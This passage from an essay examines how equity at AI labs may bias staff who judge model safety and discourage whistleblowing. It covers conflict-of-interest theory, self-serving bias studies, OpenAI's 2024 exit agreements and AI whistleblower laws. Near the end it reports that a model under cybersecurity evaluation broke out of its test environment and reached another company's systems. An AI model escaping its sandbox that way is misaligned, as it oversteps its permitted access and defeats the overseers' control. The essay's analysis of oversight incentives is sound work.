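Taint is harder to explain when the danger has hurt nobody. On Appiah's account, it comes from harm that other people have produced, and *Feeling Responsible* lists a harm that has already occurred among the typical features of its cases. If a 1% risk of catastrophe never materialises, there is no such harm to be connected with. But keeping the shares can still show what someone will tolerate. A person who happily takes winnings from a broadcaster's bet on whether a gun will fire at a sleeping man shows disregard for the man even if the gun doesn't fire.

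People may later judge money made from AI lab shares by how AI turned out. Adam Smith observed that people blame a bad intention less when it fails to have its effect, and blame more harshly when things turn out badly. If powerful AI arrives without a disaster, the unease about lab fortunes will probably fade, however reckless the labs were. After a disaster, the same shares might look tainted even to people who had been eager to buy them. Neither reaction would reliably show what the shareholders knew or were willing to accept when they held the shares.

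### What is left for lab staff

If the work already makes the engineer an accomplice, the idea of taint adds almost nothing. Mellema reserves it for people whose part was too small to make them responsible. At a lab, that might include the cook, or an accountant who heard about the skipped tests and said nothing.

Even for the lab's staff, much of the taint has little to do with equity. Mira, who took her pay in cash, belongs to the lab as much as Jonas, who holds shares, so if membership taints him, it taints her too. His shares make a difference only if he could sell them and chooses not to, because keeping them may be evidence of his attitude to the skipped tests in a way that her salary isn't evidence of hers.

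A lab accountant's attitude could also open him to an objection that goes beyond taint. *Feeling Responsible* contrasts an athlete whose teammates secretly take drugs with someone who buys cocaine. The athlete wants to win but didn't sign up for cheating, whereas violence in the drug trade is a predictable result of what the buyer wants. An accountant who joined what looked like a careful company resembles the athlete. One who took the shares expecting a reckless race to make them valuable is more like the buyer, and the objection to him is about his intention.

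An employee who holds $4.7 million in locked shares should disclose them when telling a government committee that a model is safe. The shares create a conflict of interest, whether or not they are tainted.

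## Does holding equity distort judgment about danger?

Disclosure would show the committee how much money the engineer has at stake, but not whether the money had changed the engineer's opinion of the model. The engineer may not know either. People who write conflict-of-interest rules therefore look at a person's situation rather than its effect on their thinking.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out this approach for medicine in 1993. He contrasted the primary interest, which is the purpose of the job, with the secondary interest, which is usually money. In medicine the primary interest may be a patient's health, and at a lab it may be the safety of a model. There is normally nothing wrong with wanting the money. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) made explicit that the conflict exists whether or not the money influences anyone, so employees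 who say their shares would never sway them have a conflict even if they are right.

Thompson argues against examining motives case by case because it would take an intrusive investigation, outsiders could rarely tell why someone made a decision, and the person who made it doesn't always know either. Some professionals ask others to ignore their finances and judge the decision itself. Thompson replies that most of the people affected can't judge it, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. That would be too late for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

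Thompson judges how serious a conflict of interest is by how likely the interest is to sway a decision and how much harm would follow if it did. Money is more likely to sway people when the sum is large compared with the usual income in their profession, when they have a long and close relationship with the company, and when they have a lot of discretion. The harm is greater when a decision affects many people and there is no independent review.

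Suppose the engineer joins the team that decides whether models are safe enough to release, and a failed test would delay the next model and lower the share price by $10. With 52,875 locked options and 31,250 unvested ones, the engineer would lose about $841,000 by reporting the failure, probably more than a year's salary. A cook with the same options has a much milder conflict because the cook has no part in release decisions.

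Thompson acknowledged that there was no systematic evidence linking the size of a payment to the risk of bias, however obvious the link seems. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on his work, cites research suggesting that even small gifts can influence doctors without their noticing. If the same is true of shares, limiting an evaluator's holdings might remove most of the money at stake but much less of the bias.

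Disclosure has its own problems. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a guide to research on the subject, describes evidence that advisers who disclose a conflict can feel free to give more biased advice because they have warned their listeners. Listeners may also feel pressure to go along with the disclosed interest. The committee should still want to know about the $4.7 million, but knowing may not help its members judge the model.

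### Honest mistakes and knowing ones

If the test results are confusing and a careful outsider would put the chance of a serious accident at 5%, the engineer might sincerely estimate 1% and approve the release. That would be motivated reasoning, which means believing what one wants to believe without noticing that one's wishes shaped the belief. Or the engineer might privately agree with the outsider but approve the release anyway because of the $841,000.

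Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, writes about his own shares that equity can bias what employees believe. He says it can also make a shareholder's interests differ from the world's, even if the shareholder sees the danger clearly.

The public might suffer the same accident whether staff hide a danger or sincerely fail to see it, but different precautions would help in each case. The threat of punishment could deter someone who knows the model is unsafe, but it does little to deter someone who sincerely thinks the model is safe. Hiring people of good character has the same weakness. Anthropic's reported preference for recruits who care more about the work than the money may keep out people who would knowingly misjudge a danger for money. It is less likely to keep out people who would deceive themselves, since they would honestly tell an interviewer that the work matters more to them.

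### Mock lawsuits and paid advice

Some of the clearest evidence that people's sincere beliefs follow their interests comes from bargaining experiments. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 MBA students negotiated in pairs over a motorcycle accident. One student played the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and had half an hour to settle, each paying $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff was awarded $30,560, the amount set by a judge who had read the same file.

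Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and could earn money or course credit for a guess close to the real figure, so exaggerating offered no advantage. Even so, in the 26 pairs that received no special instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, a gap equal to about 70% of the judge's actual award. About 35% of these pairs failed to settle.

In the other 23 pairs, students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap fell to $4,676, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and only one pair failed to settle. Telling students about the bias had not worked in the researchers' earlier experiments. Those students expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

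Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute self-serving bias to how people select and weigh information. They also found it outside the laboratory, among Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards negotiating over pay.

If people bend the evidence as they take it in, it should matter when they learn what they stand to gain. Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Advisers could earn a bonus for recommending a particular option to a client, and those who learned about the bonus before studying the options recommended that option more often than those who had already formed an opinion. Apparently, people find it harder to talk themselves out of a judgment they have made than to avoid making it. An evaluator at a lab is in the worse position, because equity comes with the job and the evaluator knows about it before seeing any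 test results.

These results may not apply to labs. The students argued for one side of a lawsuit, whereas a lab asks its evaluators to find out whether a model is dangerous. The students also had half an hour, imaginary legal fees and no reason to fear a wrong answer. An evaluator who misjudges the danger may die along with everyone else, and so has a strong reason to get it right.

Other differences suggest that the bias could be worse at a lab, where the stakes are much larger and the evidence is harder to interpret. Experience may not correct it. Babcock and colleagues think that litigants could learn about their own bias only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than they expected, and even then they might blame the judges. Evaluators may never find out whether their judgment was right, because if a model causes no harm in its first year, it may have been safe or the lab may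 have been lucky.

The lawsuits also don't isolate the effect of money, because the students received a financial stake and a side to argue for at the same time. Lawyers tend to be overconfident about cases they argue for clients. Stark and Milyavsky built on that finding by randomly assigning 468 students at twelve American law schools to represent one side in a personal injury case. If taking a side is enough to bias people, a lab employee with no shares who sees their job as helping the lab succeed may be biased too.

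### What bankers did with their own homes

Before the financial crash of 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known house prices would collapse and had carried on because it paid. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014). They took the names of mid-level managers from the attendee list of the industry's largest conference in 2006, and used public records to see what the managers had done with their own homes. A banker who privately expected a crash would have sold property, or at least avoided buying more.

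The comparison groups were lawyers who did not specialise in property and financial analysts who followed large companies other than housebuilders. The analysts were especially useful for comparison because they worked for similar firms and probably received similarly large bonuses during the boom. The managers did worse with their own homes than both groups, and those on the selling side of the business did especially badly. Between 2004 and 2006 many managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive houses. This was more common in Southern California, where the bubble was larger. In Los Angeles, house prices rose by more than 170% from 2000 to their peak in 2006, then fell by more than 40%.

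This is strong evidence that these managers didn't know what was coming, but it doesn't show that their pay kept them from seeing it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who weighed all the available information sensibly might also have missed the bubble, and that the managers could have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against housing stocks. Bonuses alone also don't easily explain why the managers differed from the analysts. Working with mortgages every day, among colleagues who were all making money from them, may have mattered as much.

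The study suggests that insiders at AI labs can be sincere and badly wrong at the same time, so their sincerity shouldn't reassure anyone much. Its method of inferring beliefs from shareholdings works less well here. A lab researcher who keeps every share could believe that the chance of human extinction is 0.1% or 20%, because if everyone dies, the shares will be worthless, but so will the cash from selling them. Keeping the shares is better evidence of what the researcher believes about smaller dangers, such as an accident that would bankrupt the lab but leave the researcher alive.

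A better test would be to track the same people's estimates of the danger as their equity grew, for example before and after Anthropic's listing. Their estimates could also be compared with those of DeepMind researchers, whose Alphabet stock depends much less on a single model. Comparing lab staff with outsiders would not show much, because labs may attract people who were already less worried. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how this could happen. Suppose the true risk is 10%, candidates' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and only people who put it below 5% are willing to join. The average estimate inside the company would then be 2.5%, even if nobody had changed their mind because of money.

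An OpenAI employee who commented on the essay thought this kind of selection was very real. The employee guessed that most people at OpenAI don't regard extinction as a serious possibility, and that many who take the risk seriously refuse to join, while others leave, often because of the stress. The employee also thought that quite a few senior staff no longer work for the money, since highly capable people who care mainly about money tend to leave after a few years. These are one person's impressions, but they are consistent with the idea that equity changes few people's beliefs and that the staff's views depend mostly on who joins.

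### Should labs pay risk evaluators in cash?

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, pointed out that almost everyone at the labs whose job includes warning of danger would probably lose money by doing so. Labs pay them largely in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building or releasing models. Scholl proposed that labs pay their risk evaluators in cash instead. He thought the problem was so basic that a lab that neglected it was failing at safety even if AI turned out to be easy to control.

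One reply was that equity makes a warning more credible. Suppose Mira and Jonas both recommend halting a release that would add $10 to the share price. Mira owns no shares, so she loses nothing directly, while Jonas gives up a $400,000 gain on his 40,000 shares. Colleagues who doubt the danger may take Jonas more seriously because his recommendation goes against his financial interest.

Scholl answered that a lab should act on the evaluator's estimate of the risk, preferably under rules set in advance. In Scholl's view, something is wrong with a lab's risk management if its decision depends on how much someone lost by giving the warning. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed but did not expect labs to manage risk that well.

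The argument also applies only to warnings that someone gives. The $400,000 makes Jonas more convincing if he speaks up, but it also makes him less likely to conclude that a warning is needed. If an evaluator with shares says a model is safe, which is presumably the more common result, the shares make the statement less credible.

The same commenter worried that paying evaluators separately would make them outsiders. Staff may listen to an unwelcome warning from someone they see as one of their own but dismiss it from a rival camp of safety people. This is a real concern, since an accurate warning does no good if everyone ignores it. But accountants and inspectors in other industries often keep some distance from the people they check, and an evaluator who depends on colleagues' goodwill has a new reason not to annoy them. The commenter set out both objections but still concluded that labs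 should pay risk evaluators in cash.

Others brought up the cost of replacing equity with cash. One estimated that mid-level researchers and engineers at the large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would take roughly another $600 million a year. But few of them evaluate risk, and paying 50 evaluators in cash would take about $30 million more a year. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion by going public.

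The evaluators might bear the larger cost. Mira's $400,000 in cash was worth as much as Jonas's shares when they joined, and a tenth as much four years later. Carlsmith raises a related concern that if safety staff earn much less than their colleagues, strong researchers who care about both safety and money will prefer to work on making models more capable. He distinguishes this lower pay from paying safety staff the same overall amount in cash, which is roughly what Scholl wanted. No lab can guarantee that the amounts will stay equal if its share price rises tenfold, but it could pay evaluators extra to make up for some of the growth they miss.

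The lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. A researcher who designs a test, a manager who reads the results and a chief executive who approves the release all influence the outcome, and the chief executive probably has the most equity and the most influence. Once a lab had separated evaluators from other staff, people would find it harder to move between the two groups. Scholl thought labs needed to settle who makes these decisions anyway. Another participant would have felt safer if no technical or policy staff held ordinary equity, but doubted the labs could afford it.

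That participant also suggested shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Such shares would reward caution, but an evaluator who held them would still have a reason to believe things were going well. Someone else proposed paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a large prize. Only people with other income could afford to take that job, and whoever supported them in the meantime could influence them.

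Paying evaluators only in cash still leaves some conflict of interest. An evaluator may hold shares from an earlier job at the lab, and will probably want to keep the current job. An evaluator whose warning shut the company down would have to look for work. But losing a salary that another employer would match is a much smaller loss than losing $841,000.

### What an employee can know about their own bias

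In November 2025 Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable accepting equity. Scholl said that if Carlsmith's work on Claude led him to think further training was unsafe, he could lose a lot of money by saying so.

Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real, and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. He planned to take them for now, keep thinking and asking for advice, and give them up later if his role or the situation made that seem right. He also wanted to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see the shares lose value.

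That last precaution is sensible. Someone who can repay their mortgage only if the share price holds up has more to fear from a bad test result than someone with the same shares and a modest flat. But the plan to reconsider later has a weakness, because Carlsmith will still have shares to lose whenever he reviews the decision, and he may have more to lose each time. An outside adviser with no stake in the company could help, and so could writing down in advance which changes would lead him to give the shares up.

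Another Anthropic employee with equity disagreed with Scholl more directly. They said the shares hardly affected their decisions and the good they could do with the money was worth the small risk. When they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, they did not notice the value of their shares influencing them, and were not sure they had ever thought of it at the time.

Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The experiments support this reply, because the students who heard about the self-serving bias didn't notice it in themselves either, and it was just as strong as before.

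But failing to notice a bias doesn't show that it exists. The employee conceded that outsiders had good reason to be suspicious and that nothing the employee could write would settle the matter. They thought they were biased by their friends, their secure and prestigious job, their fear of being wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the pleasure of being an insider, and that equity added very little. They may be right, but a policy on pay also has to cover colleagues who would say the same thing and be wrong, and nobody can tell from what people say which of them are right.

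Another participant asked whether someone whose judgment money could sway was right for the job. Scholl replied that nobody can yet measure the risk from AI well, so it will rarely be obvious that human survival depends on a particular decision. Honourable people who would never knowingly trade the world for money can still talk themselves into a profitable decision when the evidence is ambiguous. This is a better argument for his proposal than suspicion of greed, because an honest evaluator with millions in shares would do little harm if test results were clear.

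The participants also considered how different audiences would hear a warning. An employee who holds shares could tell colleagues that they would all lose money together and should still do the right thing. The public may hear the same employee's talk of extinction as advertising for a powerful product, so a public warning may help more if it comes from someone who owns no shares.

### Colleagues and love of the work

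The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has described developing a bias without holding lab equity. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to staff of the frontier labs, Bengio (2026) writes that for years he played down colleagues' arguments that the technology was unsafe. He says he slipped into motivated reasoning, believing whatever allowed him to carry on with research he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. He couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm until the release of ChatGPT showed him how far the technology had come.

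His account is convincing partly because it reflects badly on him. But it is one person's memory of his own motives, and it would be inconsistent to trust it while dismissing the Anthropic employee's report that equity hardly matters to them. Bengio also has an interest in how his readers respond. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing its own approach to safe AI, and in his letter he tells lab staff that it needs people like them. Having this interest doesn't make him wrong, and the same is true of an evaluator who owns shares.

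His letter also quotes Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, on why his colleagues stayed. Coxon said they had resigned themselves to the race between labs and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of things spiralling out of control. These people did not underestimate the danger. If their judgment was distorted at all, it was about whether anyone could stop the race. Equity could also encourage the belief that no one can, because someone who thinks quitting would change nothing can stay until their next shares vest without feeling guilty. Asking staff only how dangerous they think AI is would not reveal this distortion.

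People at different labs also tend to think their own company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. One commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* thought this reasoning sensible in principle, but found it worrying that so many people in so many companies believed it. The pattern resembles the mock lawsuits, in which plaintiffs and defendants read the same file and each expected the judge to favour them. Loyalty could produce the same pattern even without a financial stake. Babcock and colleagues mention a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football match between their universities, and each team's supporters counted fewer fouls by their own side than the other team's supporters did.

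Colleagues, status and love of the work therefore quite likely distort judgment more than equity does for some employees, and perhaps for most. One participant in the exchange with Carlsmith accepted this but, contrary to the usual conclusion, argued that people whose friends already push them towards a belief have all the more reason not to add a financial incentive, and should also have an explicit plan for dealing with their friends' influence.

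Rules usually concentrate on money because an institution can measure it, compare it between people and take it away. Thompson doesn't think money corrupts people more than ambition or friendship does. A lab can hardly forbid an evaluator to like her colleagues, but it can pay her in cash instead of equity.

Equity and social pressure also reinforce each other, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. A warning that lowered Anthropic's share price by $10 would cost its staff, who hold roughly 2.9 billion options and other awards, about $29 billion in total. An evaluator who owns no shares would still work with these people, and if equity makes each of them a little more optimistic, she will hear more optimism from them than the evidence supports. Replacing equity with cash for evaluators alone would leave that pressure in place, which is an argument for reducing equity more widely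 or for giving some of the evaluation to people who work elsewhere.

### Can someone be to blame for an honest mistake?

Accounts of complicity usually require an accomplice to know, or at least be in a position to know, that something wrong is going on. If an engineer becomes rich from equity and it leads them to believe sincerely that the lab's models are safe, that belief could, oddly, excuse them. A colleague in the same job who saw the danger more clearly would be more to blame for staying.

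One way to deny the excuse is to look at how the mistaken belief came about. A drunk driver may be doing their best to see the road, but they chose to drink before driving. The philosopher Holly Smith described a subtler case in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby a treatment that blinds it, unaware of the danger because he never read the journal article that warned of it. He means well when he treats the baby, so if he is to blame, it is for not having read the article. On this view, the engineer could be to blame for a sincere misjudgment if they accepted the shares knowing that the shares might cause one.

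That would be too harsh without some qualifications. Having a conflict of interest isn't wrong in itself, and Thompson allows that an institution may sometimes have to accept one. A scientist who discovers a treatment and owns the patent may be the only person who can help design a sound trial of it. The engineer may not have been offered cash instead of shares. The conflict was also much smaller before the share price rose. Much of the responsibility lies with the managers who decided how to pay evaluators and could have changed this more easily than any of the evaluators.

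It is fairer to blame people for how they handle the conflict. They can ask somebody without shares to review their conclusions, or leave the most important decisions to somebody else. They can also write down the strongest case against a release before approving it. That takes almost no effort, and a similar exercise nearly eliminated the bias in the mock lawsuits, though it may not work as well with millions of dollars at stake. Some evaluators will think these precautions are unnecessary because they feel unbiased, but they have less of an excuse if they know that biased people usually feel that way.

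How much blame staff who own shares deserve also depends on whether the shares made a difference. Jonas, who owns shares, and Mira, who doesn't, might misread the same ambiguous result for the same reasons and both approve an unsafe model. In that case his conflict didn't cause the error, and he is no more to blame for the release than she is. He may still have been careless in taking no precautions, like a drunk driver who gets home safely. But the people the model hurt couldn't know whether the shares had influenced him, and Jonas might not know either.

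## What did the 2024 OpenAI episode show about equity and silence?

An employee with sound judgment may see a danger and still say nothing about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI could cancel equity that departing employees had already earned if they would not promise never to criticise the company. This gave them a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Few outsiders knew, because departing employees also had to keep the promise secret. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained hundreds of pages of the paperwork, which show in detail how OpenAI used equity to control what people said about it.

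### How the exit agreements worked

At the time, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units rather than shares. The documents governing the units required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose every vested unit. Vox reported that staff tended to assume vested units were theirs for good, like salary already paid. Even a recruit who read the contract closely had little reason to worry about the release, because a release is ordinarily a promise not to sue a former employer.

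*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reports that the document given to departing staff went much further, banning them from criticising OpenAI for life and even from admitting that the document existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an appeal to former staff to reveal whether the promise still bound them, quotes a clause that also made them liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach, so a critical blog post could in principle cost its writer far more than their equity was worth.

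OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. In two cases that Vox examined, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". A third declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers, which were practically the only way to sell them. The company could have carried out that threat and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

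The incorporation papers of the holding company that handled the equity units gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero. They also let OpenAI decide who could take part in tender offers. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Suppose Jonas, the invented engineer with $4 million in vested shares, leaves a lab with terms like these. The lab can threaten to take back pay for four years of finished work. It can't do that to Mira, because her $400,000 is in her bank account. It could offer her new money for a promise of silence, but if she refused she would keep everything she had earned. OpenAI had leverage over employees who left because it still controlled part of their past pay. A stock market listing removes most of that leverage.

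### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He came to think there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and in April 2024 he quit, telling his team that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement and was prepared to lose his vested equity, which he said was worth roughly $1.7 million in a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald. In an online discussion that simeon_c started about rewarding him for the refusal, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

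Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so even after his refusal he was only partly free to speak.

Piper published her first report on 17 May 2024. OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Altman said the same publicly the next day, adding, "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

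On 22 May Piper published documents that made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, in three places. Executives often sign papers they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove what Altman knew. But the terms were unusual, several senior people had signed documents containing them, and OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the terms had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

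The dispute came up again when twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, who had by then joined OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the court that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. Departing employees faced the same threat whether Altman had approved it or overlooked it.

OpenAI wrote to former staff on 23 May to say that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A provision is mutual if the company has also promised not to criticise the leaver, which is more likely for a senior person with a lawyer.

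The release was awkward in practice. One former employee wanted to announce his release but was apparently still forbidden to mention the original agreement, so he asked the company for permission and received it. Another couldn't tell whether an email was enough, because the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides. In its public statement, OpenAI also made no promise about tender offers. A company spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, but this falls short of a promise to include people who criticise the company.

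On 4 June, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by "hindering any vested economic benefit", which would cover excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling their units. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for protection for people who make confidential information public after such channels have failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

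All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, and Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. The exit agreement can't have been the whole reason for their anonymity, because they hadn't left. They had jobs to lose and unvested units, and OpenAI decided who could sell their equity.

### What Anthropic did

Soon afterwards, a commentator on AI safety wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some people to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such an agreement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed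 could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against someone who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A researcher who had left in 2022 contradicted this, saying his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny having offered confidential agreements. It later released the researcher from his whole promise, not only where safety was concerned, but said it would keep honouring other obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

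Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and at many start-ups it is some weeks or months of pay. Someone who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost that money but kept their vested equity, so the pressure to sign was much weaker than at OpenAI. But while either company's agreements were secret, the public couldn't tell whether a former employee who stayed silent had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

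### Did the money keep people quiet?

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. By early June 2024, five had publicly reported being released from it. The paper's list of former staff included some who had gone on to senior jobs testing models or advising governments on AI. Several of them replied that they had never signed. The general worry was still reasonable, because a government can hardly rely on an adviser who has secretly promised never to criticise one of the companies they advise on.

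OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, but this is weak evidence that the threat was harmless, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat if nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet. Most of the former employees Piper wrote about gave in to the pressure.

It is harder to say how much criticism the public missed because of the agreement. One signatory, who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recalled that it never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity or stop them selling it. They had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism, along with the labs' informal power to withhold cooperation or make life harder for a critic's friends. Many researchers also preferred to be seen as neutral experts. This is the recollection of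 one person, who sold all their units in 2023. But the confidentiality agreements survived the reforms of May 2024, and they cover the information that only insiders have.

Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 of equity that he couldn't sell until after a stock market listing and a lockup. Within a day he was publicly advising former colleagues to sell what they could because he thought the frontier labs were overvalued. *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the equity was a huge part of Ho's net worth and that he was anxious about it. His case shows that locked shares don't always keep people silent, even when their criticism could directly reduce the shares' value. But his criticism was commercial, and his new company would sell training data to the labs. Someone accusing a lab of hiding a danger would have more to fear.

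Evidence from a larger group of companies points the other way. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, studied 663 firms involved in financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The firms granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting, and those where no insider spoke up granted even more. One explanation is that managers used the options to discourage whistleblowing. Managers would not have needed to ask for silence, because staff could see that exposing a fraud would make their options worthless.

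Sloan criticised this evidence as circumstantial, which is a serious weakness because larger grants and fewer whistleblowers could go together for other reasons. A firm that exaggerates its profits looks as if it is growing fast, and fast-growing firms often pay staff in options. Some frauds are also visible to only a few people in the finance department, so other staff have nothing to report. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly giving some participants stock and seeing who reports a fraud. But it could not reproduce much of what holds back a lab employee, such as a $4 million stake or a decade of friendships at the firm.

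If the first explanation is even partly right, equity alone could give a lab some of the silence that OpenAI demanded through exit agreements. Managers might grant equity only to attract good researchers and still end up with staff who hesitate to say anything that could hurt the share price.

### What protects staff now

Much of the protection still depends on policies that the companies wrote themselves and could change. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork, and it let former staff sell in its August 2026 share sale. In 2024 an Anthropic employee described an anonymous outside platform through which current and former staff could report the company for breaking its own safety policy. Reports went to the executive responsible for that policy, or to the board if the sender didn't trust that executive.

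California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids frontier labs to punish covered employees for reporting catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them. Labs also can't use contracts to prevent such reports. A danger is catastrophic if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may also report that a lab has broken the act.

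The law covers fewer people than its name suggests. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who reports a failed weapons test probably qualifies, but Jonas, who trains models, and an accountant who happens to hear about the test probably don't. The law also protects only reports to officials and managers, not interviews or blog posts, so a lab could probably still ask departing staff to promise not to criticise it in public. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how strictly California applies the law may matter well beyond the state.

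No federal law deals specifically with AI whistleblowers. According to the legal research group LawAI, the controversy over OpenAI's paperwork helped persuade some lawmakers that the country needed one. In May 2025 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the lab has broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors.

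*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains the gap with a recent incident. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, because most protections for private-sector staff apply only to reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking.

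In August 2026 Congress had still not passed the proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that newer and broader frontier AI proposals were also only bills or drafts in early December. Writers at the labour-law blog OnLabor prefer the federal bill to SB 53 because it would protect more workers for a wider range of disclosures. AIWI (2026), a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, also wants Congress to pass it, ideally in a stronger form. The group likes that the bill would protect reports to supervisors as well as to regulators, and would stop labs from using arbitration clauses to keep disputes out of court.

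Even a good law against retaliation may be hard to use. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that other staff may be frightened either way.

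Whistleblower laws don't protect anyone against a fall in the share price, so the hypothetical engineer at Anthropic could still lose $841,000 by reporting a failed test, even if nobody retaliated. The US securities regulator pays people who report financial fraud a share of the resulting fines, which can offset such losses. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that the federal AI bill would offer no such awards. Since Anthropic is now a listed company, its staff might be able to use the securities rules if the company misled investors about its safety tests, but not if it was openly reckless.

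### When silence becomes complicity

People who keep quiet about a lab aren't complicit if the lab does nothing wrong. So suppose that Jonas leaves while his managers are still skipping safety tests, and that the lab demands that he sign the terms OpenAI used.

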